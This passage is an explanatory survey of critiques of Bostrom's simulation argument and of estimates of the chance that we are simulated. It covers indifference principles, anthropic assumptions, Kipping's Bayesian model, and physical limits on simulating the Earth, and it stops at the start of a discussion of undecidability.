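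A reader of Birch's paper objected with a calculation. Either the 60% figure is correct, and your credence should be 0.6, or it is wrong, and you are certainly a carrier. Your overall credence should be a weighted average of 0.6 and 1, which is at least 0.6. The same reasoning applies to simulations. If 99% of people appear to be simulated, and there is an even chance that this figure is correct, your credence in being simulated should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.995.

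The calculation is sound if being simulated is the only way you could be wrong about the figure. But you might be a brain in a vat, or physicists might have made an ordinary mistake about computers. Suppose you give 70% of your credence to errors like these, 20% to the figure being correct, and 10% to simulators having misled you. Your credence in being simulated is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.298. Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, replies that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation. That may be true, but he needs a separate argument for it. Birch objects that Bostrom, too, would have to rule out vats and evil demons without also ruling out simulations.

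Simulated people might try to work out a minimum for the computing power outside their world. A simulated computer can't do more computation than the machine running it, so if planet-sized computers in our world could simulate billions of people, a real computer should be able to do the same. Birch replies that we have never built such a computer, so the simulators don't have to provide one. They only need to give us experiences that suggest we could build it.

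Birch allows one situation, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person could trust her physics and still doubt that her hands are real. Suppose you know that a simulated person has experiences exactly like yours, and that the unsimulated one of you has learned physics from the real world. You both hold the same beliefs about physics, so those beliefs are true whichever one you are. You could then be confident about the laws of nature while having no idea which of the two you were. But if the simulated person saw bananas in a different colour, you would have to become unsure what colour bananas really are. In the same way, if simulated people might have false beliefs about physics, you would have to become unsure about physics.

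Bostrom's argument would work if simulated people were generally as well informed as everyone else about the limits of computation. Birch says we have no reason to believe this, because simulators might invent any physics they like. That seems too pessimistic about ancestor simulations. A historian who wanted to rerun the twenty-first century would have to give its physicists the results the original physicists got. But Birch could fairly ask how we know our simulators would be historians.

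### Two versions of the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with much of this criticism, but he thinks it defeats only one way of arguing for Bostrom's conclusion.

In the version that fails, you start by accepting the ordinary picture of the world. It includes you, in a room with certain books on the shelf, the rest of the twenty-first century, and billions of people in ancestor simulations in the far future. You are then supposed to realise that you can't tell which of these people you are. Carlsmith replies that you can, because historians of the far future won't know which books you owned. Nobody in their simulations has your shelf, so the only person in the picture who does is not simulated.

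He compares this to waking up as a human in a white room and reading a sign about the people in rooms like yours. According to the sign, nine are simulated, one is unsimulated, and all the simulated people are squid. If you believe the sign, you know that you aren't simulated.

Carlsmith doesn't think your books prove that you aren't simulated. A simulated person could look at her own shelf, reason in the same way and be wrong. But the indifference principle doesn't explain the mistake. To apply it, you have to set aside your belief that no simulated person has your books while keeping your belief about how many simulated people there are, and the principle gives no reason to treat the two beliefs differently. Birch makes much the same complaint.

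The version that Carlsmith thinks works better begins before you have seen anything. Suppose you know only that there will be one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that somebody in one of them will own your exact collection of books. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be in one century than another, so you should treat the ten possibilities as equally likely. Seeing the books then doesn't help you choose between the possibilities, because the books exist in all ten.

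So you must give each of the nine worlds in which you are simulated the same credence as the one in which you are unsimulated. If you give the unsimulated world 5%, you must give at least 45% to being simulated. You can't give it more than 10%, because the ten credences would then add up to more than 100%. If there were a million simulated centuries instead of nine, the limit would be about one in a million.

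This partly answers Birch. You now doubt that you are unsimulated because it would be unreasonable to assume from the start that your bookshelf must be in the unsimulated century. You don't have to decide which of your beliefs to forget, and you don't have to conclude that you are simulated. If you find evidence that our descendants will run a billion ancestor simulations, you may decide it is mistaken, but you can't accept it and remain confident that you are unsimulated.

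The weak point of this version is the claim that the worlds are equally likely. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doesn't take the simulation hypothesis seriously, and he assumes that it would be very surprising if hidden, powerful agents observed and controlled our lives. Someone who agrees might want to start with a very low credence in being simulated. But all ten of Carlsmith's worlds contain simulators and simulated people, and they differ only in where you are, so the existence of simulators can't make one world more surprising than another.

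Equal credence is harder to justify when the worlds are less alike. Suppose humanity passes a law that all simulated people must be squid, and everyone expects it to be obeyed. Carlsmith compares this world with one in which some other species simulates humans and gives them false evidence that they will one day simulate only squid. If the two worlds started out equally likely, being human wouldn't show that you aren't simulated. He is inclined to accept this, but he admits that nobody has a precise rule for deciding when two worlds are similar enough to deserve equal credence. Without one, the argument could run into the same kind of contradictions as Laplace's indifference principle.

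### Should your credence match the fraction?

Weatherson thinks it likely that simulated people will eventually far outnumber unsimulated ones, whereas Bostrom says we don't yet have grounds for ruling out any of his three propositions. Even so, Weatherson denies that you must think you are probably simulated.

Weatherson's target is the indifference principle. Bostrom supports it with examples such as junk DNA, so he seems to be relying on a general rule, according to which your credence in having any property should equal the fraction of people who have it. That rule is plainly wrong when you know something about yourself. If hardly anyone likes spaghetti westerns, you needn't doubt that you like them. A more careful rule would cover only properties that you don't know whether you have. Weatherson invents a property to show that this rule fails too. (His abstract counts five readings of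 the principle, but the paper itself works through four.)

Suppose that last night you stubbed your toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. Weatherson defines a "suman" as an unsimulated person who has had exactly that experience or a simulated person who hasn't. You are almost certainly the only person who has ever had it, so nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all unsimulated people are not. If more than 90% of people are simulated, then more than 85% are sumans.

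You don't know whether you are simulated, so you don't know whether you are a suman either. Under the rule, you should therefore be more than 90% confident that you are simulated and more than 85% confident that you are a suman. But nobody who stubbed their toe last night can be both, so if you stubbed yours, at least one of those two claims is false. Your confidence that at least one is false must be less than 10% + 15% = 25%, so you should also be less than 25% confident that you stubbed your toe. But you know that you did, so the rule must be wrong.

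Restricting the rule to ordinary properties would exclude contrived ones like "suman", but Weatherson replies that no purely formal restriction can do this, because you can define "simulated" in terms of "suman" just as easily as the other way round. He borrows the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue". On a common version of Goodman's definition, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than grue. Weatherson concludes that evidence should influence our beliefs about natural properties more than our beliefs about contrived ones. Bostrom would then have it the wrong way round, because his argument makes your memory of last night highly relevant to whether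 you are a suman, but nothing you know relevant to whether you are simulated.

Weatherson is more sympathetic to a version of the rule that applies only to the credences you should have before you have any evidence. But you have evidence now, so to reach a conclusion about your present credence, Bostrom must assume that none of it bears on whether you are simulated. Weatherson sees little reason to accept that assumption.

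He suggests that simulated and unsimulated people could have different evidence even if their experiences felt identical. On one view, when you see a dagger, the dagger itself is part of your evidence. Someone who hallucinates a dagger lacks that evidence, though she may not realise it, and so does someone in a simulation who sees a simulated dagger. Another view, which Weatherson attributes to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that evidence consists of what happens to our sense organs. A wholly simulated person has no eyes, only simulated ones, so she can't have the evidence that your eyes give you if they are real. On either view, an unsimulated person has evidence that she isn't simulated. (The view based on sense organs would not reassure an immersed person who still had her own eyes.)

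Weatherson also warns that having no reason to think your evidence favours one side isn't the same as having a reason to think it favours neither. Two facts can also be relevant together even if each is irrelevant alone. If somebody tosses two fair coins, learning only that one particular coin landed heads doesn't change the probability that they match. But if you learn that both landed heads, you know that they match.

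He claims that you may be confident that you are unsimulated without breaking any rule of reasoning, even if you know that most people like you are simulated. He doesn't conclude that you ought to be confident of it.

Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, had given no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and had not addressed the original paper's arguments for it. According to Birch, Bostrom agrees with Weatherson that the principle constrains only the credences you should have before taking your evidence into account. They therefore disagree mainly about whether we have any evidence that we are not simulated.

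Bostrom's original arguments raise some difficulty for Weatherson's position. If 999 people in every 1,000 are simulated, and all 1,000 reason that they are looking at real daggers and so can't be simulated, 999 of them are wrong. Weatherson could answer that the thousandth person is right and has evidence that the others lack. That may be true, but no one can tell from their experience whether they are that person.

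Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a scientist who builds a scanner that records everything that happens to an unsimulated person in a white room. She walks into the room, intending to press a button that will create nine simulated people with exactly the experiences she is having. Carlsmith thinks that, with her finger over the button, she should be about 90% confident that she is one of the nine. If evidence includes the objects we see, the unsimulated scientist has evidence that the button is real, and she may press it without worrying. But each of the nine would be just as calm, for what seems to her the same reason.

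If Weatherson is right, the algebra still holds, but you would be free to believe that you are not simulated even if nearly everyone like us is.

### Would posthumans be afraid to run simulations?

Harris doesn't reject any of the three assumptions. He assumes that simulated people can be conscious, and he tries to show that Bostrom's second proposition is true because running an ancestor simulation would be too dangerous. His argument goes roughly as follows:

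1. No civilisation that could run ancestor simulations can be sure that it is in base reality.
2. The computers in base reality have limited power, so they can support only a limited number of simulations inside simulations.
3. A civilisation that runs simulations should expect some of its simulated people to run their own, and so on, until somebody starts one that the computers in base reality can't support.
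4. That could put an end to the civilisations involved, either because the computers fail or because simulators closer to base reality shut them down first.
5. Posthuman civilisations would understand this danger, and would care about their survival enough to avoid it.
6. Therefore almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations.

Harris thinks more efficient computers wouldn't remove the danger. A simulated civilisation might discover how to run simulations with very little computing power, but from this it could learn only about computing in its own world. The computers in base reality might still be close to their limit, and no matter how powerful they were, they could not support infinitely many layers.

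The fifth premise is the hardest to believe, given how humans have handled nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris thinks those cases are different. A country that gives up its weapons or cuts its emissions may suffer if its rivals don't, but a civilisation has a selfish reason not to run simulations whatever others do. He adds that a civilisation advanced enough to run simulations has already survived many dangers, which is some evidence that it takes them seriously.

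The contrast isn't as sharp as he makes it. Several civilisations might share one simulated universe, and if one of them overloaded the computers, those that had abstained could disappear along with it. To be safe, each civilisation would have to stop all the others from doing this, which requires a kind of cooperation that humans have been bad at.

The deterrent would also have to be almost perfect, as Bostrom says in his reply. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, and each of those willing to take the risk runs a trillion ancestor simulations. Half of all people would then be simulated even if only one posthuman civilisation in a hundred billion were willing.

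Harris's reasoning also becomes unstable if posthumans follow it to the end. They would conclude that almost nobody runs ancestor simulations, so they would have little reason to think they were simulated, and therefore little reason to fear running a simulation. But if many of them then started running simulations, they would have reason to be afraid again. Harris notes that Greene had already found this kind of instability in the decision whether to run simulations, and he remarks on the irony that people would avoid creating them because they couldn't rule out being in one.

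Harris also questions Bostrom's claim that if we ever ran ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated. If we are in a simulation, our simulators could prevent us from running one of our own. A successful attempt would therefore be some evidence that we are either in base reality or in a simulation whose simulators allow people to create more. Harris thinks that most simulators would have good reason to forbid it, in which case success would count against our being simulated.

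Harris's premises, even if all true, don't refute Bostrom's argument, because they only give a reason to accept one of its three propositions. He concludes that it is premature to assign a high probability to our being simulated, and doesn't claim to have shown that we are in base reality.

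## How probable is it that we are simulated?

Estimates range from well under one half to near certainty. Elon Musk told a conference in 2016 that the odds that we are in base reality were "one in billions", according to Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*. Chalmers, in *Reality+*, puts the chance that we are simulated at 25% or more. The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, calculates that this chance is always below 50%. The estimates differ mainly because these people give different weight to the possibility that nobody ever runs a simulation containing conscious people.

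### Averaging over what we don't know

Bostrom's formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated if you know how many civilisations run simulations and how many they run. You don't know those numbers, so you have to average over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely you think it is. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that 99.9% of people like you are simulated, and a 60% chance that none are. Your credence in being simulated should then be 0.4 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0, or about 0.4. Musk's figure makes sense only for someone who has already ruled out the possibility that there are no simulations, an assumption Kipping questioned in a comment to Scientific American.

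Bostrom thinks we have no very strong evidence for or against any of his three propositions, so we should give each a non-negligible share of our credence rather than assume that we are simulated. Harris reports that proponents of the argument recommend roughly equal shares, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reads Bostrom as giving about one third to the claim that most people are simulated. Journalists often attribute a figure of roughly 20% to Bostrom, but he now tends not to name a number, so that figure is best taken as a rough impression.

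In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers says Bostrom's reasoning supports high confidence that either something prevents large numbers of simulated people from existing or we are simulated. This is compatible with a credence of one third that we are simulated, even though one of Bostrom's propositions says we "almost certainly" are. Suppose most people are in fact simulated, but you are only one-third confident of that. Then the first two propositions are false, yet you have no reason to be almost certain that you are simulated.

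Chalmers reaches his estimate by multiplying the probability that conscious simulated people like us are possible by the probability that, if they are, enough of them will exist to outnumber unsimulated people. If each probability is 50%, for example, the result is 25%. Each of his "sim blockers" lowers one of these probabilities. The first is zero if computers can't be conscious, and the second is low if civilisations die out, lose interest or deliberately avoid creating conscious simulations.

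The appendices add two blockers that Bostrom's propositions don't obviously cover. First, posthumans might fill the universe with robots, or with biological people re-enacting history on other planets, and these could outnumber simulated people even if there were many simulated people. Second, we might be the only humanlike civilisation in the galaxy and happen never to run simulations. Chalmers finds the second more plausible in advance than a rule that stops civilisation after civilisation, because only one civilisation has to fail or abstain.

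Chalmers argues that even a doubter should give each of the two steps a probability of 10%, which leaves a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith (2025) quotes this passage in *Simulation Scenarios* and accepts 10% for the first step, on a broad understanding of a conscious humanlike simulation. For the second, he asks how likely it is that creating many billions of simulated people would be feasible and that anyone would bother. Someone who put that chance at 1% would end up with a credence of 0.1%. Nobody has a good way to measure either probability.

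### Why Kipping's answer stays below one half

Kipping merges Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations of conscious people. The alternative hypothesis is that one base reality and N simulated worlds exist. He gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability of 1/2, meaning its probability before considering any evidence.

Bayes's theorem then tells you how to adjust the odds: multiply them by how much likelier your evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Kipping begins with the only evidence that a thorough sceptic would allow, which is that you are a thinking being in some kind of reality. That is certain on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. If there are no simulations, you are in base reality. If there are N of them, you are simulated with probability N/(N + 1). The average is

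P(simulated) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × N/(N + 1) = N/(2(N + 1)).

If the hypothesis that simulations exist posits one simulated world, the probability that we are simulated is 0.25. With nine simulated worlds it is 0.45, and with a billion it is just under 0.5. It can't go above 0.5 however many there are, because you began with half of your credence on the hypothesis that there are no simulations, and nothing has changed that credence.

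The ceiling of one half is therefore just the prior. Someone who started 90% confident that simulations exist would get a ceiling of 90% from the same calculation. Bostrom objected to the even split on these grounds, telling Scientific American that you could as well spread your credence evenly over his three propositions, giving each one third, or divide up the possibilities in some other way and get whatever answer you like. Kipping also doubts the even split, but he thinks it may give simulations too much weight, since a hierarchy of worlds within worlds is a much more complicated hypothesis than a single physical world. His calculation is a good answer to Musk but gives little reason to settle on 50%.

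Kipping also considers the evidence that our world hasn't produced any simulations of this kind. Suppose base reality runs ten simulated worlds, half the simulated worlds at each level run ten of their own, and the computing power runs out after three layers. The layers contain 10, 50 and 250 worlds. Of the 311 worlds, counting base reality, 280 run no simulations (all 250 in the last layer and 30 of the others). You would therefore have about a 90% chance of living in a world without simulations if this hierarchy existed, and a 100% chance if it didn't. This evidence lowers your credence in the hierarchy from 0.5 to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

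In this model base reality runs simulations. We have not run any, so Kipping infers that we can't be in base reality if the hierarchy exists, and 0.47 is therefore also the credence that we are simulated. This inference treats a world that has not run simulations yet as one that never will. The people of base reality also lived through a time before their first simulation, and we might be those people. The mistake hardly matters to the result, because without the evidence that we have run no simulations the answer would be 0.498.

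### An equation for the number of simulated people

Kipping doesn't try to say how large N is. Two computer scientists, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, approach that question with an equation modelled on Frank Drake's, which estimates the number of alien civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of mostly unknown factors. Their version gives the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one:

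N_sim / N_re = (f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal × f_Eff) / (1 + C_Env).

The terms are:

- f_Civ, the fraction of people in a civilisation's whole history who have access to extremely advanced computers;
- f_Ded, the share of that computing power which they devote to simulating conscious beings;
- R_Cal, the number of brains that each of those people could simulate in real time if they used all of it;
- f_Eff, the efficiency of the simulation, which is 1 divided by the number of physical operations that the outside computer needs for each logical operation inside;
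- C_Env, the computing power needed for a simulated person's surroundings, as a multiple of what her mind needs.

R_Cal is very large. A computer as heavy as a human brain, running at one billionth of the theoretical maximum for its mass, could simulate about 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains. The other terms reduce the result. f_Civ is low if a civilisation dies out early, and f_Ded is low if it finds simulations immoral or dull.

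Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think Bostrom understated C_Env. He pointed out that human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits a second, but working out which bits to send may be very hard. They compare his reasoning to calling chess easy because a game has only three possible results. Even so, R_Cal is large enough to allow for surroundings that need far more computing than the minds. If the surroundings needed a million times as much, the computer in their example could still support more than 10¹⁹ people.

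Nested simulations make the biggest difference. The simulated people eventually build advanced computers too, and the outside machine has to perform every operation on those computers. Their computers are part of their surroundings, so C_Env must be at least f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal, even if they use their computers only for simulations. This product is then in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio of people at each level to people at the level simulating it. It cancels, so the ratio must be less than f_Eff.

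If every logical operation took ten physical ones, each level would have less than a tenth of the population of the level running it. Across all levels, less than 10% of people would be simulated. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider f_Eff, the ratio of logical to physical operations, "most likely under 50%", since even an advanced civilisation would probably need more than two physical operations for each logical one. Surprisingly, simulations within simulations make simulated people rarer.

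This works only if simulators let their simulated people reach that stage and then supply all the computing they use. As Bostrom says of nested simulations in general, the simulators could intervene before then. A historian interested in the early twenty-first century has no need to run the simulation for another thousand years. In a simulation that stops early, C_Env never grows as the cancellation requires, so the bound of one half doesn't apply and the fraction of people who are simulated could again be close to 1.

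Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also describe their fraction as a baseline, which other evidence should raise or lower. The steadiness of our world might count against the idea that it is simulated. They count Fermi's paradox in favor of the idea, since we see no sign of aliens although the galaxy has had ample time to produce them. If distant regions of a simulation were kept simple to save computation, they would contain no life, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider this perhaps the most convincing argument that we are simulated.

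### Does your existence count as evidence?

Kipping gives even odds to there being simulations and there being none. He doesn't change those odds in light of your existence, because somebody would exist either way. But many more people would exist if there were simulations, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes your existence evidence for simulations. The answer can change your credence that you are simulated from under one half to almost 1.

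According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group of beings you compare yourself with. According to the *self-indication assumption*, you should also treat your existence as evidence that many such observers exist, and favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many it predicts.

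Suppose there are either no simulations or nine, both cases are equally likely a priori, and every world has the same population. You might be in any of eleven worlds: the only world in the first case, or the base reality or one of the nine simulations in the second. On the self-sampling assumption, the first world has probability 1/2 and the other ten have probability 1/20 each. You are therefore simulated with probability 9/20, or 0.45, which is Kipping's answer. On the self-indication assumption, the case with simulations is ten times as likely as the case without them, because it contains ten times as many people. Each of the eleven worlds then has probability 1/11, and you are simulated with probability 9/11, or about 0.82.

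In general, self-sampling gives N/(2(N + 1)) and self-indication gives N/(N + 2):

| Simulated worlds (N) | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| 999 | 0.4995 | 0.998 |

If you know what fraction of people are simulated, Bostrom's indifference principle sets your credence that you are simulated equal to that fraction. Under both assumptions, your credence should be 0.9 if there are nine simulations. The assumptions differ in how likely it is that there are any simulations, so the principle won't help you choose between them.

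Each assumption has an awkward consequence. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Bostrom describes an urn that contains either ten numbered balls or a million, with even odds. If you draw ball number seven, you should be almost sure that there are ten, because that draw is 100,000 times more likely with ten balls than with a million. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to your place in the order of human births, and concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Self-sampling, with all humans as the reference class, supports this conclusion. Self-indication blocks it, because your existence makes a larger population more likely, which exactly cancels the effect of your early place.

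But the self-indication assumption may be worse. In Bostrom's counterexample, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. The same reasoning applies to simulations. Suppose you assign a prior probability of one in a million to there being a trillion simulated worlds, and the rest to there being a single unsimulated world. Self-indication would still make you 99.9999% sure that you were simulated, while self-sampling would leave your credence at about one in a million.

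Another difficulty with self-sampling is choosing the reference class, the group of beings we compare ourselves with. Chalmers discusses an argument that ants can't be conscious, because if they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, and we should be surprised not to be ants ourselves. Few people would accept this as a way to settle whether ants are conscious. The physicist Sean Carroll has used similar reasoning against the simulation argument. He argues that most simulated worlds would have too little computing power to run simulations, so we should expect to live in one of those, yet our world seems able to support many simulations. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers replies that we should compare ourselves only with beings who have experiences like ours, and that most of them live in worlds with plenty of computing power.

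Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, denies that you should give everyone equal weight. He imagines that a computer running a random program produces your experience, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The program has to generate the history of the universe and then locate one mind in it, which might take more or fewer bits for a mind in a computer than for one in a skull. If simulated people outnumbered the rest by 1,000 to 1 but each took 20 more bits to find, their combined weight would be about a thousandth of everyone else's, and you would almost certainly be unsimulated. Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three propositions don't exhaust the possibilities. However, he has no practical way to calculate the weights, and readers who don't think of themselves as the output of a random program have little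 reason to use them.

### Thomas's argument from expected numbers

Thomas believes we are much more likely to be simulated than not, and he argues for this without claiming that most people are probably simulated. He asks you to suppose you are unsimulated. Your evidence about physics and human nature is then evidence about base reality, so you can use it to estimate what your descendants will do. (This avoids Birch's complaint about trusting our physics while doubting our surroundings.) Even if they will probably run no simulations of the twenty-first century, the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high if there is a modest chance that they will run an enormous number.

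In his example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance of no simulated people like you and a 10% chance of 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare three possibilities:

- you are unsimulated and there are no simulations, which gets a weight of 9;
- you are unsimulated and there are simulations, which gets a weight of 1;
- you are simulated, which gets a weight of 100, since there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated person in the second case.

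The odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which is the same as the expected ratio. Thomas proves that the odds can't be lower than this ratio if the rest of your evidence is irrelevant. They may be higher, because you could also be in a simulation whose creators live in a world quite unlike yours.

The proof doesn't require self-indication, but the 10% is harder to justify without it. In the example of the eleven worlds, learning that you are unsimulated leaves only two. With self-indication they are equally likely, but with self-sampling the lone world is ten times as likely as the other. Under self-sampling, then, learning that you are unsimulated is strong evidence that there are no simulations. To be left with 10% in Thomas's example, a believer in self-sampling would have to start out about 92% confident that the simulations exist. She can accept his theorem and still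 object that 10% is too high.

Thomas worries more about the rest of your evidence. You seem to know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, whereas a typical simulation would only make its world look that way. Few people whose universe really is old and empty are simulated, so the expected ratio drops if you compare yourself only with them. If you include everyone whose universe looks old and empty, you leave out something you know that suggests you are unsimulated. Thomas tentatively answers that you may not know the universe is old and empty, because once the way things look makes it likely that you are simulated, it is no longer reasonable to take the universe's age at face value.

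### If we ran simulations ourselves

Bostrom thinks that if our descendants switch on a computer full of conscious people, they should conclude that they are almost certainly simulated too. That is easiest to accept if the new people have exactly the same experiences as their creator, as in Carlsmith's example of the scientist with the scanner. If their experiences are different from hers, the creator knows she isn't one of them. Chalmers imagines pressing a red button that creates a trillion people who each remember pressing a green one. You can't be any of those people. But for all you know, someone with a green button created a trillion people who press red ones, and you might reasonably suspect that you are among them.

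Kipping reaches Bostrom's conclusion by a different argument. If we ever run simulations, we will have ruled out the hypothesis that nobody does, and we will have to reassign the half of our credence we had given it. In the three-layer hierarchy described earlier, 31 worlds run simulations and only one of them is base reality, so our credence in being simulated would rise from just under one half to 30/31, or about 97%.

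Thomas objects that a discovery raises the odds that you are simulated only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people are. He credits the philosopher Peter Lewis with the point that most simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations, so finding some in your own world could be strong evidence that you are unsimulated. Thomas imagines that base reality runs 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops. There are then 10,100 simulated worlds, and only 100 of them contain simulations. If you knew all this but not which world you were in, the odds that you were simulated would be 10,100 to 1. If you then found that your own world ran simulations, the odds would fall to 100 to 1, because base reality was certain to run some and nearly all of the simulated worlds run none.

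Thomas adds that our evidence might only be that a laboratory *appears* to be running simulations, since we would see the machines working but not anyone's experiences. He sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely than unsimulated ones to come across such a laboratory.

Both sides can be right because they start from different credences. If Thomas's arrangement and a single world with no simulations have equal prior probability, the odds that you are simulated start at about 1 to 1 with self-sampling and 5,050 to 1 with self-indication. With self-sampling, most of your credence in being unsimulated comes from the single world. Finding simulations in your own world rules out the single world, so the odds rise to 100 to 1. With self-indication, the same discovery lowers the odds to 100 to 1.

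## Can physics or computer science settle the question?

All of these estimates rest on guesses about what posthumans could do and would want to do. Some physicists have tried to avoid them. If no computer could produce a world like ours, we aren't in a simulation, however many civilisations would like to run one. And if computed worlds have telltale flaws, we could look for them.

### How much energy would a simulated Earth take?

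Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that information is physical. A computer has to store its bits in something and use energy to erase them. Vazza, an astrophysicist, uses two results from physics to work out the energy a simulated world would require.

The first is Jacob Bekenstein's limit on how much information a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E (counting its mass as energy) can hold at most

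I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The second result is that erasing one bit at temperature T costs at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the two gives 2πk_B T E R / (ħc). Vazza generously assumes that the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space. He considers three simulations:

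| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules of energy, and a full simulation of it would need about 10³⁰ times as much. Simulating only the Earth in the same detail would require converting about 140,000 suns into energy before the program could start, then using roughly as much again for every step.

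For the third simulation, Vazza looks for the coarsest resolution our experiments wouldn't have exposed. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so they pass right through the planet, and the most energetic one anyone has detected had a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm. At that resolution, setting up the Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza agrees that an advanced civilisation might manage this.

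Running the program is harder. To follow such a neutrino, it has to advance in steps of 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so it must update each bit about 2.4 × 10³¹ times per simulated second. Vazza treats a black hole as the fastest possible computer, which could update each bit at most 5.6 × 10¹⁷ times per second. One simulated second would therefore take about 1.3 million years. (Vazza gives 14 million, apparently because of an error in converting from seconds.) A cooler black hole would take about 100 million years.

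These figures depend heavily on the size of the time step. Vazza also tries steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. One simulated second then takes a few hours at most, and the power required falls by a factor of more than 10²⁶, to roughly that of a bright quasar. He still considers this impossible in practice, because the power would all have to pass through a microscopic black hole.

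The first two rows of the table have a more basic problem. Bekenstein's formula gives the most information something with the Earth's mass and size could hold, but Vazza treats this maximum as the minimum a simulator would have to store. He admits that a simulator might need less. In earlier work he found that very roughly 10¹⁷ bits are enough to describe how the large-scale web of galaxies develops. But he thinks a simulation without errors on any scale would need nearly the maximum.

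Bostrom says in his FAQ that Vazza's criticism misses the point, because he never proposed a simulation of that kind. His estimate covers brains and leaves out almost everything nobody looks at. For example, a simulator could give physicists a believable reading at a neutrino detector, which is a small amount of data, without having to move the neutrino through thousands of kilometres of rock in steps of 10⁻³² seconds.

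*Frontiers in Physics*, which had published Vazza's paper, later printed a reply by Edge and Brown (2026), who summarise it in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They make the same complaint about detail. Vazza had anticipated it and had answered that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, the simulator soon needs a model of the whole planet down to very small scales. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without arguing for it, since different people's observations only have to agree where somebody checks.

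They also object that the simulators' universe need not follow our physics. Vazza concedes this, and he generated a million imaginary universes with different values for six physical constants, such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a machine with modest power could run the low-resolution Earth in real time. The constants in those universes differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't claim that anyone could live there. If the outside world had entirely different laws, he says, we would be like conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never think of gravity. On social media, Vazza (2026) responded to the commentary by joking that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" for ever, and said that he stood by his result.

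The objection about different physics keeps the simulation hypothesis possible, but it does little to support Bostrom's argument. He uses known physics to estimate what posthumans could compute. If that physics made ancestor simulations impossible, we would have no reason to expect our descendants to run any, and our being simulated would be only a possibility that nobody can rule out. His argument therefore depends on the objection about detail, which is the stronger of the two.

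Newspapers had already announced a disproof of the simulation hypothesis in 2017, after the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that a common method of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers breaks down for certain materials. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each extra electron doubled the memory required, 300 electrons would require 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) times as much, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the title of a blog post that the hypothesis "has not been falsified; remains unfalsifiable" (Aaronson, in *Because you asked*). Bostrom points out that simulators could use quantum computers, or could skip the calculation and make up a plausible result.

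### Is our universe something that no program could produce?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no amount of computing power could simulate our universe. They imagine that physicists complete a theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise, and write it as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements it cannot prove.

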